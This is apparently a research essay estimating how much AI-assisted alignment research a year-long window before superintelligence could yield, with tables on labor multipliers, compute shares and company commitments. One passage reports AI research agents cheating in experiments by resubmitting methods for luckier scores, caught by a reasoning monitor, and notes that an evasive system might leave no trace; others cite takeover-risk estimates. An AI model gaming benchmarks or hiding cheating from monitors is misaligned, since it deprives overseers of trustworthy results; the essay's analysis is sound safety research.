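Chan and colleagues, associated with the research organization GovAI, propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Three of the metrics could directly compare safety research with capabilities research, and several others would help estimate the quantities the conversion depends on.

| Metric | What to measure | Use in a conversion |
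|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI systems | Performance on safety tasks and capabilities tasks | Shows which kind of research AI can take over sooner |
| Controlled trials | Results of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI | Gives a speed-up for each kind of task |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gains that each team reports | Gives a cheaper but less objective estimate |
| Time tracking | Hours that researchers spend on each activity | Shows how much work people still do |
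| Reviews of past work | Share of AI outputs with defects, at each level of oversight | Helps to estimate how many errors get through |
| Compute records | Distribution of compute among research activities | Shows how much alignment research receives |

The first three rows list the metrics for comparing the two fields. Surveys are the easiest place to start, and could soon replace some of the guesswork about Greenblatt's exponent. Suppose capabilities researchers report five times as much labor and alignment researchers report three times as much. The exponent relating the two is log 3 divided by log 5, or 0.68. If the alignment researchers were too optimistic and the true factor was 2, the exponent would be 0.43. A modest survey error could therefore change the answer considerably, but even rough surveys at several companies would be better than a single forecaster's estimate.

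Controlled trials don't rely on self-reports. A company could give similar researchers the same safety task and the same compute, let half of them use AI, and compare the results. It could then repeat the trial with a capabilities task. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible, because it requires recruiting skilled people and designing rules for how they work with AI. The results would also depend on the tasks chosen. A trial using only automatically scored tasks would favor the kind of alignment work that AI already does well.

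Existing tests have a similar bias. According to Chan and colleagues, most of them cover software engineering, and researchers still need more tests of generating ideas, choosing among them, and safety work such as interpretability. Companies might also publish good results and leave out weak ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

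### From test results to researcher-years

Converting the agents' work into researcher-years requires knowing how long people would have taken to get the same results. Neither Anthropic study measured this, because the human researchers stopped well before reaching the agents' scores. If the two people in Wen and colleagues' experiment could have reached 0.97 in another four weeks, the agents' five days were worth about 0.15 researcher-years. If they would have needed six months, those five days were worth one researcher-year.

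The experiments also used far fewer agents than would run during a window. Wen and colleagues used nine and Chen and colleagues used five per failure, while Finnveden's cluster would run 46,000 AI researchers. The experiments showed that agents tend to converge on similar ideas, and that this can be a disadvantage. But neither team increased the number of agents step by step, so we can't estimate the size of the parallel penalty from their results.

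These studies also can't show how often the undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues warn about would occur. Experiments with a metric can detect only the errors that change the score. Kirgis and colleagues could judge open-ended work because the graders had already spent months on the same questions. Reviewers in a window would not have that advantage, because the AI systems would be working on questions that no person had answered.

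The agents' honesty in these tests may not be typical of later systems either. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, with the help of an AI monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A system that did try might leave no trace of cheating in its reasoning, and its results could look just as good on the benchmarks.

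## One window calculated under each set of assumptions

Nobody has measured the multiplier for alignment research as a whole, so any total rests on assumptions. Working through one example under each set of assumptions shows how much each matters. Suppose a window lasts 12 months, 500 people do alignment research, and the labor multiplier for capabilities research rises from 3 to 15, growing by the same percentage each month.

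These numbers are illustrative. The 500 is a round number slightly below the 600 people in technical AI safety, and the AI 2040 roadmap uses 3 and 15 for the period leading up to the superhuman coder. The window's length is a guess. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, Finnveden expected superintelligence to be months or years away once AI made alignment research more than three times as fast.

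### The average multiplier

A multiplier that rises from 3 to 15 by a steady percentage does not average 9, the midpoint. It grows by about 14 percent a month and has reached only 6.7 after six months, so it spends more than half of the window below 9. The correct average is:

average = (end − start) / ln(end / start) = 12 / ln 5 = 7.46

If alignment research gets the same multiplier as capabilities research, 500 people produce about 3,700 researcher-years. About 1,150 of these come in the first half of the year and 2,580 in the second. The first month adds 134 and the last adds 585, so a developer that has to stop a month early loses far more than one that starts a month late.

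With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.6, the multiplier for alignment rises from 1.9 to 5.1. That is also steady percentage growth, so the same formula applies and gives 3.26. If people instead keep a fixed share h of the work at their old speed, growth slows as the multiplier nears its limit, and the average becomes:

average = ln((1 + 14h) / (1 + 2h)) / (h × ln 5)

| Assumption about alignment research | Multiplier at the start | At the end | Average | Researcher-years |
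|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Same multiplier as capabilities research | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 3,700 |
| Capabilities multiplier to the power 0.6 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 1,600 |
| People keep 10% of the work | 2.5 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 2,150 |
| People keep 20% | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1,550 |
| People keep 40% | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1,000 |

The exponent and a human share of 20 percent give nearly the same total, although the exponent is a forecaster's guess about the whole field and the human share describes a specific limit. They agree only for this range of multipliers. If the capabilities multiplier rose from 15 to 100 over a second year, the exponent would give about 4,700 researcher-years and the 20 percent share about 2,200. Someone planning for a moderate speed-up can use either assumption, but for a fast takeoff the choice changes the total by a factor of two.

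### Results and chains of thought

The totals so far count labor, and converting them to research progress requires adjusting for the compute that experiments need. Greenblatt's rule of thumb does this by raising labor to the power 0.55. By that rule, capabilities research makes as much progress in the 12 months as people would make in 2.9 years without AI. The next table shows how much progress alignment research makes if its labor multiplier is the smaller one, which averages 3.3.

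| How much alignment progress depends on labor | Years of alignment progress in the window | Equivalent researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| As much as capabilities progress (0.55) | 1.9 | 950 |
| Much more (0.9) | 2.9 | 1,450 |
| Entirely (1.0) | 3.3 | 1,600 |

Alignment research therefore keeps pace in this window if its compute needs are very low, and otherwise falls up to a year behind.

If the important work is serial, progress depends on how far a single chain of thought can advance in the window. It could advance 7.5 years if the whole labor multiplier came from faster work, or 2.7 years if higher speed accounted for only the square root of the multiplier and additional copies for the rest. In the toy model where alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years, four of the problems need 25 years of serial thought each. The most favorable total, 3,700 researcher-years, is almost four times the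 labor that model requires, but none of those four problems would be a third finished.

### Counting the same window from the machines

A bottom-up count starts with the number of copies. Under the definition Kokotajlo and Lifland use, a superhuman coder gives a company 30 agents for every human researcher, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. At that ratio, 500 alignment researchers would have 15,000 agents. If the agents worked for all 12 months and counted as full researchers working at that speed, they would supply 450,000 researcher-years, about 120 times the top-down figure of 3,700.

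Three corrections account for the gap.

| Correction | Researcher-years left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None: 15,000 agents × 30 times human speed × 1 year | 450,000 | – |
| Thirty agents per person are worth 30^0.6, or 7.7, because of the parallel penalty | 115,000 | 3.9-fold |
| The agents only write code, which is half of research labor | 7,600 | 15-fold |
| The agents get this good only at the end of the window | 3,700 | 2-fold |

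The third row uses Kwa's assumption that research labor grows with the square root of coding labor. After the parallel penalty, each person has 230 times as much coding labor, so the labor multiplier is about 15. This matches the roadmap's figure for the superhuman coder partly by luck, because Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would go about 100 times as fast, which would make the multiplier 10.

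Most of the gap comes from the work the agents cannot do. If they could do the whole job from the first day, as Finnveden's estimate assumes, only the parallel penalty would apply and the window would yield 115,000 researcher-years.

The two counts also differ in how much human staff matter. In the top-down count, another 100 alignment researchers add about 750 researcher-years to the window. In the bottom-up count, with the number of agents fixed, they add 100 to a total of 450,000. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the common claim that most of the relevant safety work will happen at the last moment, which would make today's work marginal, and grants that the claim has some logic. The claim is convincing if AI labor simply adds to human labor, but if AI multiplies what people do, a larger and better-prepared field gets more out of the same window.

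### The share of AI labor that alignment receives

The top-down totals assume that each alignment researcher gets as much AI labor as each capabilities researcher, but a company could give alignment researchers far more or far less. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks possible responses by how much political will they need. Plan A requires strong international cooperation. In Plan B, the US government secures extra time for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to reduce misalignment risk. In Plan D, the company as a whole does little, but a small internal team has some compute. Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

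The plans differ in how much time they provide as well as in how they divide labor, but this comparison uses a 12-month window throughout.

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes a situation much like Plan D. Ten employees of an AI company are seriously worried about misalignment, but their employer is in a hurry and unwilling to do much about it. Their proposals must be cheap, need little compute and cause colleagues little trouble, or the company will reverse them. They can still gather evidence of risk, add simple safeguards and do alignment research, including research that other companies could use.

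Suppose their company has 1,000 researchers, so the ten are 1 percent of the staff and get 1 percent of the AI labor. At the other extreme, the company stops all capabilities research and gives the ten all of the AI labor, as Finnveden's cautious group would. The table applies the parallel penalty of 0.6 to the additional AI labor and keeps the human team at ten.

| Share of the company's AI labor | Researcher-years with the same multiplier as capabilities | With exponent 0.6 | If people keep 20% of the work |
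|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 33 | 31 |
| 5% | 196 | 86 | 40 |
| 10% | 297 | 130 | 43 |
| 20% | 450 | 196 | 45 |
| 100% | 1,180 | 516 | 48 |

In the first two columns, redirecting all the AI labor multiplies the result by 16. Without the parallel penalty, it would multiply it by 100, for a total of 7,500 researcher-years if alignment had the same multiplier as capabilities. In the last column, it adds barely half, because ten people can check only a limited amount of work. A company in that position would have to redirect its human researchers too. If all 1,000 switched to alignment and were as good at it as the original ten, the window would yield about 3,100 researcher-years instead of 48. They probably wouldn't be that good at first, but even at a tenth of their normal output they would add more than all the additional AI labor.

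Even a developer that redirected all its AI labor would not spend all of it on alignment in the narrow sense. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary of the plan, lists other uses for AI labor in this period, including security, controlling systems that may be misaligned, demonstrating dangerous capabilities to governments, and developing verification technology for international agreements. If half of the AI labor went to these tasks, effective alignment labor would fall by about a third rather than half, because of the parallel penalty.

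### What companies have committed

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment in 2023, when it pledged its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had at the time. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that the company never fulfilled the pledge. Its leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team broke up within a year of the announcement.

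The pledge would in any case have provided less compute than it suggests, because it covered a fixed stock of chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 17 times as much compute at the end of 2025 as at the end of 2023. A fifth of the earlier amount would be just over 1 percent of the later one. A commitment meant to help during a window has to be a share of the compute the company has at the time.

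More recently, companies have moved resources after security incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had shifted 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training new models to safety work, according to the HeadTopics news summary *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was reassigning 100 more. Both companies' figures cover safety broadly, and OpenAI's reassigned staff also work on security, so alignment research gets only part of the increase.

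The better move for alignment depends on what limits the research. In the table, raising alignment's share of AI labor from 1 to 10 percent roughly quadruples the result if people can use all the additional work, but increases it by less than 40 percent if they keep a fifth of the work. In the second case, 100 experienced alignment researchers would add about 310 researcher-years over 12 months.

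Outsiders can't easily check these shares. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the companies' publications and finds a clear decline in the safety share at Anthropic and a slight improvement at Google DeepMind. But its author points out that safety research may be as large a part of Anthropic's work as before, while its product teams have started to publish more. Publications also reveal little about how a company divides its AI agents between safety and other work.

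### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and shows the highest total divided by the lowest. The ranges are judgments. The range for the final multiplier is the 80 percent interval that Greenblatt's co-author gave for the speed-up of AI research at the point where a developer should pause. The last column repeats the calculation assuming people still do 20 percent of the work, except in the row that varies this share.

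| Input | Range | Effect on the total | Effect if people keep 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of one company's AI labor | 1% to 100% | 16-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Capabilities multiplier at the end of the window | 5 to 100 | 7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Parallel penalty, for a company that redirects everything | 0.4 to 0.75 | 5-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Length of the window, with the same rise in the multiplier | 6 to 24 months | 4-fold | 4-fold |
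| Exponent relating alignment labor to capabilities labor | 0.4 to 1 | 3.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Share of work left to people | 5% to 50% | 3.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
| Dependence of alignment progress on labor | 0.55 to 1 | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Number of alignment researchers, with AI labor in proportion | 300 to 600 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

If AI labor converts freely, how the company divides it matters more than anything forecasters are trying to estimate about takeoff. The final multiplier has the second-largest effect. The exponent ranks in the lower half of the list, although it gets much of the attention in arguments about whether alignment falls behind.

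With a fifth of the work left to people, the length of the window becomes the most important input, followed by the share of work left to people and the number of researchers. That human work limits the gains from more copies, better copies and a larger share of them. The human share changes the total only about threefold, but it determines which other inputs are worth debating, so a company that could measure only one input should probably measure that share.

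A bottom-up count also requires an assumption about how many tokens equal a second of human research. Raising that number from 10 to 1,000 divides the total by 100, a larger change than any row in the table makes. This is a good reason to prefer the top-down count while people still do a substantial part of the research. Once they don't, multiplying the size of the human staff is no longer meaningful, and it is hard to avoid converting tokens into research time.

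### Why no total shows that the labor is enough

A total of 1,600 researcher-years is nearly three years of work by the present technical safety field. Whether that is a lot depends on how much work alignment needs. It is more than the 1,000 researcher-years required in the toy model, but less than 3 percent of the 60,000 required in the illustration where alignment takes the present field a century. The conversion does not help to choose between these requirements, because all its inputs describe the supply of research rather than the problem.

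*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to estimate the requirement by placing alignment on a scale of difficulty with other undertakings. The method is to judge how hard the others were, estimate how much work has gone into alignment so far, and compare its progress with theirs after a similar amount of effort. This addresses the right quantity, but it requires people to agree on how far alignment research has come, and alignment researchers disagree about which of their results are valuable.

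The amount of alignment research needed may also grow during the window. In the example, capabilities research makes 2.9 years of progress in the same 12 months, so the developer ends the year with a more capable system to align, and methods that were good enough for the earlier system may not work on it.

The roadmap behind the multiplier of 3 doesn't treat it as sufficient. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and willing to slow down for several months at great cost. Even with AI systems speeding up safety research, it describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome. It also treats safety research as the product of labor, compute, and a third input that it calls wisdom, judgment or taste. A total in researcher-years measures labor and gives little indication of whether a developer will have enough wisdom, judgment or taste.
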